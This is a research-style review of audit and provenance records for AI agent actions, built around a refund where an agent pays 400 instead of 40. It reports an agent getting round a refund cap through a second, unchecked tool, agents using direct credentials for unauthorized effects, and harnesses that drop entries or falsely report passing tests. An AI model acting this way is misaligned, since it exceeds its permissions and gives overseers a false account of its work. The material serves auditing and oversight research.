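As Zhao points out, this omits the arguments that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. For order 17, the required fields would show that the support agent asked to make a payment and got permission, but not that the amount was 400. The draft also requires an organization to version its policy, but doesn't require each audit event to include the version that applied. A company could therefore fill in every required field and still have no evidence of whether a payment exceeded a cap.

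Munoz (2026), in *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions*, proposes an addition that would close part of this gap. One record is tied to the exact bytes of the authorized request, and a companion record is tied to the exact bytes of the request the system sent. If someone authorized a payment of 40 and the system sent 400, the records would not match. Comparing them wouldn't have caught the misread approval if the authorized request was already for 400.

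Of the three histories of order 17, the formats best capture the one in which the agent used a second tool. Even the AIMS minimum would show a refused request to the refund tool followed by an allowed request to another one. An investigator would still need the arguments to know that both requests were for the same money, and the model's input to know whether the agent had seen the reason for the refusal. The store credit case is harder, because showing that a rule was missing requires a full copy of the policy, which none of the formats requires. The misread approval case depends on the model's input and on what the supervisor meant. Kühlewind and Birkholz would keep the supervisor's words, and OpenTelemetry can keep the model's input if someone enables it, so a shop might want both.

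### Hashes instead of content

To protect privacy, Sharif's format replaces text with a hash. The audit record must not contain raw inputs or outputs, and it includes a tool call's parameters only as a hash. If the shop needs the original text, it has to store that text in a separate system with its own access controls and link it to the audit record by the record's identifier.

A hash lets an investigator confirm that a stored copy matches the original, but it can't replace the copy. If the shop deleted the supervisor's message, the hash would not show whether the message was "refund order 17" or "refund the kettle".

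Short, predictable data can be recovered from a hash by trying every possible value. Suppose that an investigator knows the format of the refund tool's parameters and is missing only the amount, which was at most 1,000. There are 100,000 possible amounts in cents, and a laptop can hash them all in less than a second to find the match. This would recover the 400, but an outsider who obtained the log could do the same. Sharif's draft says that nobody can reverse such a hash, which is true of a long message but not of a payment. The shop could prevent the guessing by adding a secret random value before hashing and keeping that value in its restricted store.

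### Logging duties in law

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. This duty has been postponed. According to Zhao, it begins on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery. Sharif's draft still gives August 2026.

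The Act describes the logs' purposes more than their contents. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, support monitoring after its sale, and let the organization using it monitor its operation. Article 12 lists minimum contents, such as the period of use and the people who checked the result, only for remote biometric identification. The article doesn't mention policy versions, refused attempts or tool arguments. A company could therefore comply with the Act and still be unable to tell whether a failure came from a missing rule or a bypassed one.

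The shop may have no such duty, because a refund assistant does not clearly fit any use listed in Annex III. A bank's agent that helps decide who gets a loan would fit one.

Technical standards could fill in the details. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a project on logging by AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970. Sharif lists it among the standards that his format supports, but he describes it as a standard on life-cycle processes, which is the subject of ISO/IEC 5338, so his mapping is not evidence that the format meets the logging standard. Zhao reviewed drafts from several standards bodies in September 2026 and found that those he could read did not specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent.

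### Time, storage and privacy

Recording tool calls adds little delay, even when the record includes the full arguments, the output and the policy decision. Aegis stores all of these and has a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. Nian and colleagues report that in a test of 1,000 calls, the delay was at most 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of calls and at most 23.1 for 99%. A model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so the median delay adds less than 1% to that time.

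However, Aegis's check wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). In a busy shop, such errors would annoy customers and fill the log with refusals unrelated to misbehavior, which an investigator counting refusals would have to exclude. Aegis also recorded which agent made a call, but not the full chain of people and agents that had delegated the task to it.

Storage is a bigger concern for the model's input than for tool calls. OpenTelemetry advises against recording tool definitions by default because they can be large. Sharif recommends keeping each record under 64 kilobytes and has validators reject any record over 256 kilobytes. A long conversation would exceed either limit, so the model's input has to be stored separately.

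How long to keep provenance records is partly a legal question. The AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months. Sharif recommends twelve months for those systems and six for others. Six months could be too short for a shop. If a customer complains in month seven that the agent refunded the wrong order, the record may already be gone. An investigator also couldn't compare the payment with a year of earlier store credits to judge whether a rule was missing.

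However, under Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, people can ask an organization to erase their personal data. In Sharif's format, the shop would replace the affected record with a "tombstone", which keeps the time and the original type of action but not the content. A tombstone for order 17 would show that a tool call had taken place and that someone later deleted its details. The erasure right has an exception for data needed to establish or defend a legal claim, so the shop could keep the record during a dispute. This exception doesn't help if the customer asks for erasure before anyone notices the overpayment.

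The records that help most in diagnosing a misunderstanding are also the most sensitive. A supervisor's message and a customer's complaint may contain names, addresses or health details. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest keeping such content under separate control, with only a hash in the shared record, and encrypting parts of a record so only a particular auditor can read them. They also warn that identifiers can reveal a lot even without the content. If the same identifier follows a request from the shop to its payment provider and then to a delivery company, each of them can link the customer's activity across services. They suggest replacing the identifier with an unrelated code when the request passes from one organization to another. An auditor then needs the table that matches the codes.

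These compromises leave the evidence in several places, each with its own deletion rules. If the shop keeps audit records for twelve months and message texts for 90 days, from the fourth month on it can prove that a supervisor sent something before the payment, but not what the supervisor wrote. The text of an approval, the model's input and the policy in force should therefore be kept as long as the payment record they explain, and it should be possible to suspend deletion as soon as someone reports a problem.

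## Can the record itself be trusted?

The shop runs the harness that wrote most of the records about order 17. An employee could edit the log after the customer complains, or the harness could write a false entry. Cryptography protects well against later edits but does very little about entries that were false or missing from the start, and careful readers miss many of those too.

### Hash chains and signatures

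Nobody knows a practical way to produce two different texts with the same hash. A hash chain uses these fingerprints to tie log entries together. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for checking agents' permissions, each row holds a running number, the hash of the previous row, and its own hash, which covers the row's content as well as the other two values. With invented and shortened hashes, the log of the second-tool history might look like this:

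| Row | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | customer asks for 400 | 0000 | 8c1f |
| 2 | refund tool rejects 400, cap is 100 | 8c1f | e27a |
| 3 | second tool pays 400 | e27a | 51d0 |

If someone deletes or rewrites row 2, the hash stored in row 3 no longer matches, and a program that recomputes the chain from the start will detect the mismatch.

A person with full control of the log can get around this by changing row 2 and recomputing every later hash. They can also delete the last rows, because no later row refers to them. To catch such changes, someone outside the shop has to hold a copy of a recent hash, called an anchor.

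A digital signature adds evidence of who vouched for an entry. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. This stops an outsider from forging the shop's log, but the shop has the private key, so it could rewrite the log and sign the new version.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) adds an anchor that nobody in a dispute controls. The recorder takes the hashes of a batch of entries and repeatedly combines them in pairs until one hash remains. It links that hash to the one for the previous batch and publishes the result on a blockchain as the anchor. An auditor can then check one entry against the published hash using a few intermediate hashes, without seeing the other entries. In tests on simulated agent activity, the recorder caught every edit, deletion and reordering, with no false alarms. Anchoring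 cost $2.30 per 100,000 events.

According to the paper, the recorder protects the events it receives but doesn't guarantee that it receives all of them. If an intruder takes over the machine, later entries may be false, and the intruder can also rewrite earlier entries that the recorder has not yet anchored.

### False records that pass the check

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested whether a hash chain catches false records written by the harness itself. They modified aider, a program that runs coding agents, and gave it a hash chain over its own log. In 14 runs, aider left the model's reply out of the log. In another 14, it added a false passage in which the agent reported that "every test passes". The hash chain verified on all 28 records, as designed, because nobody had changed the entries after aider wrote them.

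They also found a harness that loses entries without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used research program, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends three at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It also drops calls that contain an argument it doesn't accept. In 28 runs with the model GPT-5.5, 37 of the 412 tool calls the model sent were missing from the saved records. The missing calls came from 19 of the runs, and the records of those runs all looked complete.

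An outsider usually has nothing to compare such a record with. Dai and colleagues had a language model read the source code of sixteen agent frameworks to find out whether any keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. The model quoted a file and line for each verdict and found no framework that does. Three keep a log to which the software only adds entries, and one of those has a checksum that the software computes itself. The other thirteen keep no such log. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and also found no framework that passes. People rechecked only the disputed verdict, on aider, and sided with the first model. The audit did not cover agents without public source code, such as Claude Code.

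### What readers notice

Dai and colleagues measured how well an investigator can spot a false record by reading it closely. They ran five harnesses twice on each of fourteen programming tasks, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent, for 140 runs in total. Eight of the tasks were modelled on failures in real products, and six came from a standard benchmark. The researchers then repeated the tasks with models from two other companies.

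Three models and a panel of human volunteers read the records. Each reader also received two items that the harness had not written: the output of the failing test before the run and the final code changes. The model readers had to say what the agent did, what the fault was and whether anyone had altered the record, and to quote the passages they relied on. A program then labelled each quoted passage with its author and counted it as corroborated if it came from anything other than the agent's own words. This standard is generous because it accepts tool output that the harness itself filed.

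To test alteration, the researchers copied 115 records and, in each copy, removed one entry, rewrote one, or added one for an event that never happened.

| Reader | Named the fault | Evidence it called corroborated | Evidence actually corroborated | Altered copies flagged | Clean copies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96% | 41% | 85% | 42% |
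| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel | 11 of 14 tasks | not measured | not measured | 37% | 10% |

The models were good at naming the fault, partly because of the two outside items. Given those items and no log, Sonnet 5 named the fault in 64% of runs. The models were much worse at judging their own evidence. Their estimates of the corroborated share were 18 to 55 percentage points too high, and only 16% to 22% of their quotations came from text written outside the harness.

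Gemini flagged 85% of the false records, but it also flagged 42% of the clean copies. If one record in a hundred were false, Gemini would flag about 42 of the hundred, and at most one of those flags would be right.

These rates apply to careful forgeries, and a clumsy edit would be easier to catch. The researchers repaired their alteration program five times, until Sonnet 5 could no longer reliably pick out the altered copy when shown both versions side by side.

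The results also depended heavily on how the question was worded. When asked only what had happened, Sonnet 5 quoted aider's invented passage as the agent's own report in all 14 runs. It flagged all 14 records when asked directly whether the record was faithful. But the direct question didn't help with omissions. Sonnet 5 flagged 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply as unfaithful, along with 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek flagged more of the faithful records than of the incomplete ones.

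### A second writer

A harness has to call the model, and it has to act on files and programs. Dai and colleagues put a separate recorder at both points, outside the harness's control. This second writer keeps a ledger of every request to the model, every reply, every program started and every file changed. Comparing the ledger with the harness's record takes three steps:

1. Split the record into units, such as a piece of the agent's text, the arguments of a tool call, or a tool's output.
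2. Look in the record for each unit in the ledger of model traffic. A unit that is missing from the record is an omission.
3. Look in the ledger for each unit in the record. A unit that is missing from the ledger is an invention or a rewrite.

For the 84 runs with GPT-5.5, on three harnesses, the researchers fixed all the rules before any of the records existed. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 clean records. It also correctly reported missing tool calls in 15 of the clean SWE-agent records. To test whether the rules were too lenient, the researchers compared clean records with the ledger of an unrelated run, and the check flagged every one.

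Reaching zero false alarms took tuning. Harnesses log some text that they never send to the model, so the check needs exemptions for that text in each log format. On an earlier set of 115 clean records, the check wrongly flagged 37 with the exemptions named beforehand and one after the researchers added more. The rules then continued to work on GPT-5.5's runs, and later on two more harnesses, with no false alarms on 56 clean records and 52 of 56 alterations found. A team with its own log format should expect to do similar tuning.

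The comparison misses some false entries. It doesn't cover the prompts that the harness writes, so an invented user message would pass. It also can't verify the last tool output of a run, because the harness never sends that output back to the model. If the shop's agent stops as soon as it pays the 400, the payment confirmation is the last output, and the harness could change the amount to 40 without creating a mismatch. The payment provider's own record would expose the change.

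A harness could give the same false information to both the model and the log, in which case the ledger of model traffic would contain it too. The researchers built such a harness, which reported failed tests as passed. The second writer had also logged the exit code, a number that a program returns to the operating system when it finishes. The exit code exposed the false reports in all 11 runs where tests had failed.

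Finally, if the shop runs both the ledger and the harness, it could rewrite both, leaving the model's provider with the only independent copy. For the 84 runs, the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls matched the ledger byte for byte. The provider returned copies of only about three quarters of the calls for the two harnesses added later.

### Counting matches

Dai and colleagues tested whether the comparison could be fooled on purpose by giving a model the rules and the ledger and asking it to add one invented entry to each of 100 records. All 65 attempts with new text failed. The other 35 repeated a genuine sentence from the same record, and all of them passed because the check tested only whether a sentence had occurred, not how often. A stricter version, in which each occurrence in the ledger could match only one entry, stopped all 50 attempts in the second round but caused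 some false alarms on one log format.

How-provenance counts repetitions and why-provenance ignores them, a difference that matters for the four refunds of 100. If the shop's log shows one refund of 100 and the payment provider's shows four, a check that ignores repetitions matches all four to the single entry. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes a test that an agent's log passes only if the approved actions it lists as completed match the changes observed in the world one to one. In that paper, the agent's own runtime reports the changes, but the shop would need to get them from the payment provider.

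In *Authority at Commit Time*, Salas (2026) tested this kind of comparison on actions that bypass the approved route. In his design, agents can propose actions, but only a central service can carry them out. When every action went through the service, its 18 commands matched 18 outside effects. When he also gave agents direct credentials, they produced eight more effects that the service had never authorized. Comparing the service's records with the outside system's journal exposed all eight. The shop could find payments made through its second tool in the same way if the provider's list is complete, but only after the money had gone.

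### The fourth email

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, by Zhao and colleagues, illustrates the limits of a signed log with a firm whose policy P-7 requires an approved grant for every external email with an attachment. In state E, the last of the paper's five evidence states, the agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it verifies. The log lists three emails, but the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account, and the authorization server has no grant for the fourth.

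The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that its log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. P-7 applies only to the agent's emails, so the missing grant is a violation only if the agent sent this one. The verdict on this email is "undecidable" until another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the sending program, shows who sent it.

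Zhao and colleagues prove that a better way of reading the records would not help. They call a decision rule sound if it answers "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. If two histories leave exactly the same records, but the claim is true in one and false in the other, a sound rule cannot give either answer.

1. The rule sees only the records, so it must give the same answer for both histories.
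2. If it answers "supported", it is wrong about the history in which the claim is false.
3. If it answers "contradicted", it is wrong about the history in which the claim is true.
4. A sound rule can therefore only answer "undecidable".

The claim is that the fourth email did not violate P-7. The surviving records are identical whether an employee or the agent sent it.

### Why one exception is enough

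The same reasoning explains why a claim that every email complied is much easier to disprove than to prove. Suppose the records establish that the agent sent a particular email, and a complete log of grants contains none for it. The agent then broke P-7 in every history that fits these records, so finding other missing records can't make the claim true.

Suppose the agent's log lists 300 emails and every one has a grant. The agent could also have sent a 301st email without a grant that the log omits. If no independent record would have shown that email, the records would be the same whether or not it was sent, so they can't establish that every email had a grant. The verdict has to be "undecidable", even though all the evidence is favourable. The firm can prove compliance only if something outside the agent's control, such as a gateway that every email must pass through, would have recorded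 the extra email.

Signing the log doesn't change this, since an unlogged 301st email leaves the 300 signed entries as they were. Approvals need independent evidence too, because an approval recorded only in the agent's own log would look the same if nobody had given it.

Zhao and colleagues assume in their proofs that the agent and the team running it may leave actions out of their log but never invent any. Dai and colleagues show that a harness can both omit and invent actions. If log entries can be invented, disproving a claim also takes more evidence. In state C, where the gateway delivered an email that had no grant, the agent's own log entry helped show that the agent had sent it. A dishonest operator could add such an entry to blame the agent for an employee's email. The firm would then need independent proof of both the delivery and the sender's identity.

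Numbering log entries can reveal some omissions. In *HANSARD* (2026), independent recorders monitor five points, including calls to the model, tool calls and writes to memory, and number the entries at each one. If entry 41 follows entry 39, an auditor knows that entry 40 is missing. The recorders have to assign the numbers, because a harness that numbers its own log can omit an action without leaving a gap. An action that reaches the outside world without passing through any of the five points also leaves no gap in the numbering.

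### When the log is missing

If the harness's log is lost or untrusted, outside records can replace much of it. Dai and colleagues withheld the log and gave readers only the programs and files that the sandbox had recorded, the harness's terminal output, and the two outside items. Sonnet 5 named the fault in 86% of runs without the log and 91% with it. The figures were 70% and 74% for Gemini, and 73% and 81% for DeepSeek. This evidence was not fully independent of the harness, which had printed the terminal output.

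Sometimes only the final text survives, as when someone pastes several agents' work into a report. For such cases, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, developed the method mentioned earlier, in which each agent slightly favours certain words according to a secret key. An auditor who holds all the keys slides a window along the text, scores each stretch against every key, and marks a change of author where the best-matching key changes. This assigns most tokens to the right agent.

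Finding the agent at fault is much harder than finding who wrote each passage. A test on transcripts of failed runs used a small language model to look for the agent at fault in three ways.

| How the model searched | Names in the transcript | Names removed, with signals | Names removed, no signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole transcript at once | 54% | 24% | 4% |
| step by step | 33% | 22% | 0% |
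| by repeatedly halving the transcript | 43% | 22% | 0% |

Removing the names reduced the method's accuracy by a third to more than half. The signals are still far better than nothing, but the method picks the wrong agent more than three times out of four, so its results can't justify blaming anyone. A stronger model would probably do better on all these tests, because this one often failed even when the transcript contained the names.

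The agents also have to cooperate by adding the signals as they write. The researchers did not test deliberate forgery. Ordinary editing weakens the signals somewhat. For example, translating the text into Chinese and back lowered the share of correctly assigned tokens by about five points.

For order 17 the method would add little, since the shop has one agent and nobody doubts that it made the payment. Nian and colleagues state in *Auditable Agents* that this kind of recovery can't check whether an action followed a policy or repair a record that someone altered. The surviving text doesn't contain the version of the cap in force, the refusal or the supervisor's approval, unless an agent mentioned them.

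### Which diagnosis suffers most

A false or incomplete record most undermines a finding that the agent bypassed a rule, because that finding often depends on a single entry, the refusal from which the agent learned of the cap. If that entry is missing, the agent appears never to have received the rule and to have made the second-tool payment only because it happened to pick an unchecked tool. If the shop adds a refusal that never happened, an agent that was never told about the cap appears to have bypassed it. The shop has a motive to do this if it wants the model's developer to pay.

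A refusal also leaves few traces elsewhere. The payment provider has no record of it, because the refund tool stopped the request before any money moved. SWE-agent's missing entries included a refusal and the attempt that caused it. Readers often overlook such gaps. In the test with 115 altered records, Sonnet 5 noticed 39% of the omissions and 66% of the inventions, while DeepSeek noticed 22% of the omissions and 80% of the inventions. The best place to look for a missing refusal is the model provider's copy of the next call, because the harness normally passes the refusal on to the model.

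A finding that the agent misread an instruction is nearly as fragile. Changing "refund the kettle" to "refund order 17" in the log would move the blame from the agent to the supervisor, and any rerun would then test an instruction the agent never received. But the messaging system and the model provider normally have copies of the supervisor's words too, so the shop would have to change or lose several records to hide them.

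A finding that a rule was missing depends least on the harness, because the main evidence is the policy itself. The shop could add a clause on store credit after the loss and backdate it, or rewrite the preamble so that a cap on store credit seems to have been the plan all along. Hashes work well against such later changes. If the shop deposits a hash of every new version of its policy with an outside party, it can't alter a version afterward without creating a mismatch. It also can't quietly withhold one, because the outside party would hold a hash that matches no document the shop has produced.

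## How accurately can the cause be found from a record?

Even if the record of order 17 is complete and unaltered, someone still has to find the cause in it, which for a long run can mean reading dozens of messages and tool calls. Researchers call this failure attribution. They test it by collecting failed runs, deciding the right answer for each, and counting how often a method finds it. On most of these tests, the best methods identify the faulty step in half of the runs or fewer. The shop also needs to know why the faulty step happened, and identifying the step doesn't explain that.

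### The first benchmarks

Who&When, a 2025 collection of 184 failed runs, labels the agent responsible for each failure and the step at which it made the decisive mistake. Most of the runs involve teams of cooperating agents. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that even leading models were very poor at finding that step.

*MASIF* (2026) reports that Cemri and colleagues analyzed 1,642 traces from seven frameworks to build the MAST taxonomy, which has 14 failure modes in areas such as ambiguous specifications, poor coordination and inadequate checking. *TRAIL* (2025) labels errors turn by turn in 148 traces of software repair and general assistant tasks.

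### Which step is to blame

Researchers define the decisive mistake differently. In one Who&When run, a web-browsing agent couldn't open the documents it needed, and the original label put the decisive mistake at step 3. Barke and colleagues relabelled the run and chose step 33. The run could still have succeeded after the early trouble, because the coordinating agent had passed the job to an agent that handles files. It became unrecoverable when the file agent saved a PDF in one place and then tried to read a file that didn't exist.

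*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a rule about roles. If one agent invents a fact and a checking agent fails to catch it, the checker is at fault, because the run was recoverable until the check failed. Under this rule, the blame for the misread approval on order 17 could move from the agent to a component that should have checked the amount.

People who share a definition agree fairly well. Barke and colleagues' three annotators independently labelled 30 runs, and their agreement averaged 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. On a similar scale, Chen and colleagues' annotators reached 0.72 for the responsible agent but only 0.64 for the step. Because annotators sometimes disagree, a method that disagrees with their label is not always wrong.

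*Who&When Pro* creates its own failures so that it doesn't have to rely on judgment to find the cause. It replays a successful run exactly up to some point, inserts an error, and lets the run continue. It keeps the case only if the error turns success into failure, as *ReCast* (2026) explains. This produced 12,326 failed runs whose decisive step is known. *AgenTracer* (2025) also plants errors, and it corrects steps in failed runs to find the decisive one.

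### Four ways to search a trace

The simplest method is to give a language model the whole trace and ask which agent and step caused the failure. Variants involve showing the model one step at a time, or repeatedly asking it which half of the trace contains the mistake. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven models the whole trace for 126 of the Who&When runs. GPT-5.5 did best, naming the right step in 45.2% of them, compared with 11.9% for random guessing. Two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, scored between 45.2% and 50.0%. Such a small gain suggests that the traces and labels are part of the difficulty.

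Other methods trace how an error spread from step to step. In an example from *DeFA* (2026), one agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and step 19 reports the resulting count. For each suspect step, a model judges whether a correct alternative was feasible and would have made the run succeed. It selects step 16, which matches the human label. Rafi and Kim's *FALAT* (2026) also searches along the dependencies between steps. It found the right step in 46.0% of Who&When runs by automatically assembled teams and 29.1% of runs by hand-built ones.

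Barke and colleagues check each step against explicit constraints:

1. A model derives general constraints from the tool descriptions and, if there is one, the written policy.
2. At each step, it adds constraints based on the run so far. If an agent reports 11 available T-shirt options, for example, that number must match the tool's output.
3. Code or a model checks the constraints that apply and logs each violation with its evidence.
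4. A judge model reads the trace and the violations, and picks the first step that explains the failure. It can overrule a violation that seems irrelevant.

On the 39 failures by a retail agent, adding the violations raised the share of correctly identified steps from 29.9% to 42.7%. A cheaper version, which derives all the constraints at once, costs $0.18 per run, compared with $0.05 for the judge alone. Of the four methods, this one is the closest to a policy audit, but it has the same gaps as the policy. If no clause covers a store credit, issuing one wouldn't violate any constraint derived from the policy.

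In a replay, the investigator restores the run to just before the suspect step, corrects only that step, and reruns the rest. In Chen and colleagues' tests, replay raised the share of correctly identified steps from 30.3% to 33.3%, a small gain for the effort.

A rerun can also succeed by luck. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) replayed 536 failures three times each and verified that everything before the chosen step matched the original, yet some failures did not recur. *ReplayRCA* (2026) therefore compares each correction with a placebo that restores the run at the same step and in the same way but repeats the original action. A correction is credited only with the improvement it makes over the placebo.

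*ReplayRCA* acknowledges that a correction can beat the placebo without identifying the cause. For example, asking a supervisor "pay 400 on order 17?" just before the payment would probably have prevented the loss in all three histories.

The table gives the best result for each set of runs among the methods described here.

| Failed runs | Number | Method | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically assembled teams | 126 | whole trace, newest models tested | 45–50% |
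| Who&When, hand-built teams | 58 | search along dependencies | 29% |
| Barke and colleagues, retail | 39 | constraint checks | 43% |
| Barke and colleagues, cloud incidents | 42 | judge with a checklist of failure types | 83% |
| Barke and colleagues, web and file tasks | 44 | constraint checks and checklist | 36% |
| Barke and colleagues, mixed earlier data | 45 | constraint checks | 62% |
| Chen and colleagues | 220 | replay | 33% |

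The score on cloud incidents is high in large part because the runs were short. Half of them had three steps or fewer, while the median retail run had 36. The rows also use different models and definitions, so they don't show which method is best.

### Before, during and after a run

Some faults are visible before an agent does anything. *CatchBench* tests whether an auditor can find permissions in an agent's configuration that its task doesn't need. The shop's second payment tool might be an example. Auditors are scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms. Across 1,187 configurations, the best model scored 0.695, compared with 0.601 for flagging every permission.

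One of the six sources of configurations always listed the necessary tool first, so a rule that flagged everything after the first item found all 510 excess permissions without error. A perfect score on that source therefore reflects only the order of the list.

Methods used during a run try to predict failure from the steps so far. Their score is the chance that they rank a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, so guessing gives 0.5. On customer-service runs, no method reached 0.70, even with the complete trace. On coding runs, size alone gave 0.794 after the first quarter, because failed runs tended to be shorter. Adding information about how the steps depended on each other raised the score by 0.005, which could be chance. Even a reliable warning would only give the shop a reason to pause the agent, without identifying the cause of the failure.

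### When the trace misleads the reader

Who&When's logs contain what the agents wrote but not what they received. Chen and colleagues estimate that this prevents developers from reliably attributing at least 21% of the failures in the dataset. They then measured the effect by removing parts of the record from their own 220 runs.

| Record given to the method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
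| complete | 66% | 30% |
| without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| also without the task, configuration and system design | 54% | 17% |

This is good experimental support for storing the model's exact input. Knowing the agents' roles is often enough to guess which agent was responsible, but finding the step that caused the failure depends much more on knowing what input each agent received.

A trace can also omit changes made to a tool call after the model writes it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, studied 47,828 shell commands (typed instructions to a computer) from real coding sessions. Software between the model and the target program sometimes changed a command, for instance by stripping quotation marks or cutting off the end. The trace then contains the model's original command followed by an error message, so the model seems to have made a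 mistake.

To detect such changes without running the commands again, Yang and colleagues replaced the program that would execute each command with one that only reported the text it received. They then used the receiving program's grammar to check whether that text still meant the same thing.

Two people labeled a sample of failed commands by cause, and the study kept the 102 on which they agreed. In 56 of these, the command failed because the software had altered it. A judge model that read the whole trace detected none of the 56 and attributed 97 of the 102 failures to the agent's model. When it read the trace step by step, it correctly attributed 29 of the 56 to the software, but it also wrongly attributed 20 of the other 46 to the software. Comparing the commands sent with those received identified 54 of the 56, with one false alarm.

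Qwen2.5-72B, the model that read the traces, is now old, and a newer one would probably find more clues in the error messages. But if the shop's agent had requested 40 and the harness had delivered 400, a trace that recorded only the final payment would mislead any reader.

Other automatic judges err in the agent's favor. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu, Shukla and Huang examined whether failures on a software benchmark came from the agent or from a defect in the task, such as an ambiguous specification or a broken test. Human agreement was 0.929 on the same kind of scale, and the best automatic judge, GPT-5.2 Codex with the ability to run code, reached 0.833. Weaker judges invented plausible defenses of the agent and blamed the task too often. An investigator therefore can't discount automatic judges' accusations on the assumption that such judges are always too harsh.

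### Why the right step is not a diagnosis

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) calculates the decisive step in simulated customer-service runs. This step is the first database change after which the correct actions can no longer produce the right final state. For order 17, it would be the entry for 400 in all three histories. Finding this step every time would not be enough to tell whether a rule was missing, the agent bypassed one, or the agent misread the approval.

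The shop left the missing rule out before the run began, so its absence isn't a step in the run. The same method has trouble with omissions, where the agent made no harmful change but failed to do something necessary. In those cases, the method labels the point where the agent gave up.

Labels for the type of failure come closer to separating policy gaps from misbehavior. *Who&When Pro* has 18 error types covering perception, reasoning, planning, action, verification and coordination, but none of those areas concerns whether a rule existed. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) reviewed 263 failures and includes a useful category for cases where the agent left out behavior that someone had already requested. To assign that category, a reviewer must establish that the requirement reached the agent.

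| Existing label | Closest diagnosis | What the label leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to follow instructions or plan (Barke and colleagues) | bypassed rule | whether the agent evaded the rule knowingly or carelessly |
| Plan that doesn't match the user's intent (Barke and colleagues) | misunderstood intent | whether the agent misread a goal or a rule |
| Under-specified request (Barke and colleagues) | misunderstood intent | whether the agent should have asked |
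| Ambiguous specification (MAST) | missing rule or misunderstood intent | which of the two |
| Task defect (Hu and colleagues) | missing rule | whether the fault was in the text, the tests or the environment |
| Disclosed behavior left out (coding agents) | bypassed rule | whether the agent chose to ignore it |

The accuracy of automatic judges varies across the relevant labels. When given violations and a checklist, Barke and colleagues' judge identified 61.1% of the plans that didn't match the user's intent, up from 5.6% with the checklist alone, and 66.7% of the failures to follow instructions. It never identified an under-specified request, although those made up a third of the retail failures.

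The misread approval could fall under either of two labels. If the ticket mentions one damaged item worth 40, the agent had the information it needed and misread the supervisor's intent. If nothing in the record identifies the item, the request was under-specified. One line in the ticket could move the case from a category the judge usually recognizes to one it always missed.

### A proposed test for the three diagnoses

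None of these benchmarks measures whether an investigator can tell the three causes apart. The test proposed below would, but it has no results. It extends a deletion test that Zhao suggests in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. Zhao's test would plant known violations, delete parts of the complete records, and score correct verdicts, correct answers of "undecidable", false findings of violation and the time per check. The extension would add the question of why the harm occurred to Zhao's question of whether an agent broke a policy.

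1. Build groups of runs that all end with the same bank transfer of 400 to a customer. Each group has a run with a missing rule, one with a bypassed rule and one with a misread approval. A fourth run, in which the harness changes 40 to 400, tests for the error that Yang and colleagues found.
2. Save a complete record of each run, including refused attempts and the model's exact input.
3. Delete one kind of information at a time from copies of the records, then delete pairs. Each deletion has to cover every place where the information appears, because a refusal can survive in the model's next input or in its reasoning.
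4. Ask people and models to choose one of the four causes or "undecidable", and to cite the evidence that settles the case or name what is missing.

The table shows some single deletions. In the bypass run, the cap exists only in the refund tool's code, so the agent learns of it from the refusal.

| Deleted information | True cause | Another history that fits the rest | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
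| policy text | missing rule | the prompt contained a cap and the agent ignored it | undecidable |
| refusal | bypassed rule | the agent chose the unchecked tool first and never learned of the cap | undecidable |
| complaint about one item | misread approval | the supervisor meant the whole order | undecidable |
| call as the model wrote it | altered call | the model requested 400 | undecidable |
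| number of tokens used | any of the four | none | the true cause |

The test's designers should also build the alternative histories and check that the shortened records are identical. If they are, "undecidable" is the only sound answer, by Zhao's argument about histories that leave the same records. The last row is a control because the missing token count is not relevant evidence. An investigator who becomes unsure without it is reacting to the gap itself.

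The test needs three separate scores:

- *Correct diagnoses* are the share of decidable records for which the investigator names the true cause.
- *Correct refusals* are the share of undecidable records for which the investigator declines to name one.
- *False accusations* are the share of records that don't establish a bypass but for which the investigator reports one.

No single score is enough, because an investigator who always answered "undecidable" would make no false accusations but also no correct diagnoses. The evidence an investigator cites also matters. In *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?*, counting any flagged defect as a success, rather than only the right one, overstated detection by up to 54 percentage points. An investigator who reports a bypass because the customer sounded angry should get no credit, even if the agent did bypass a rule.

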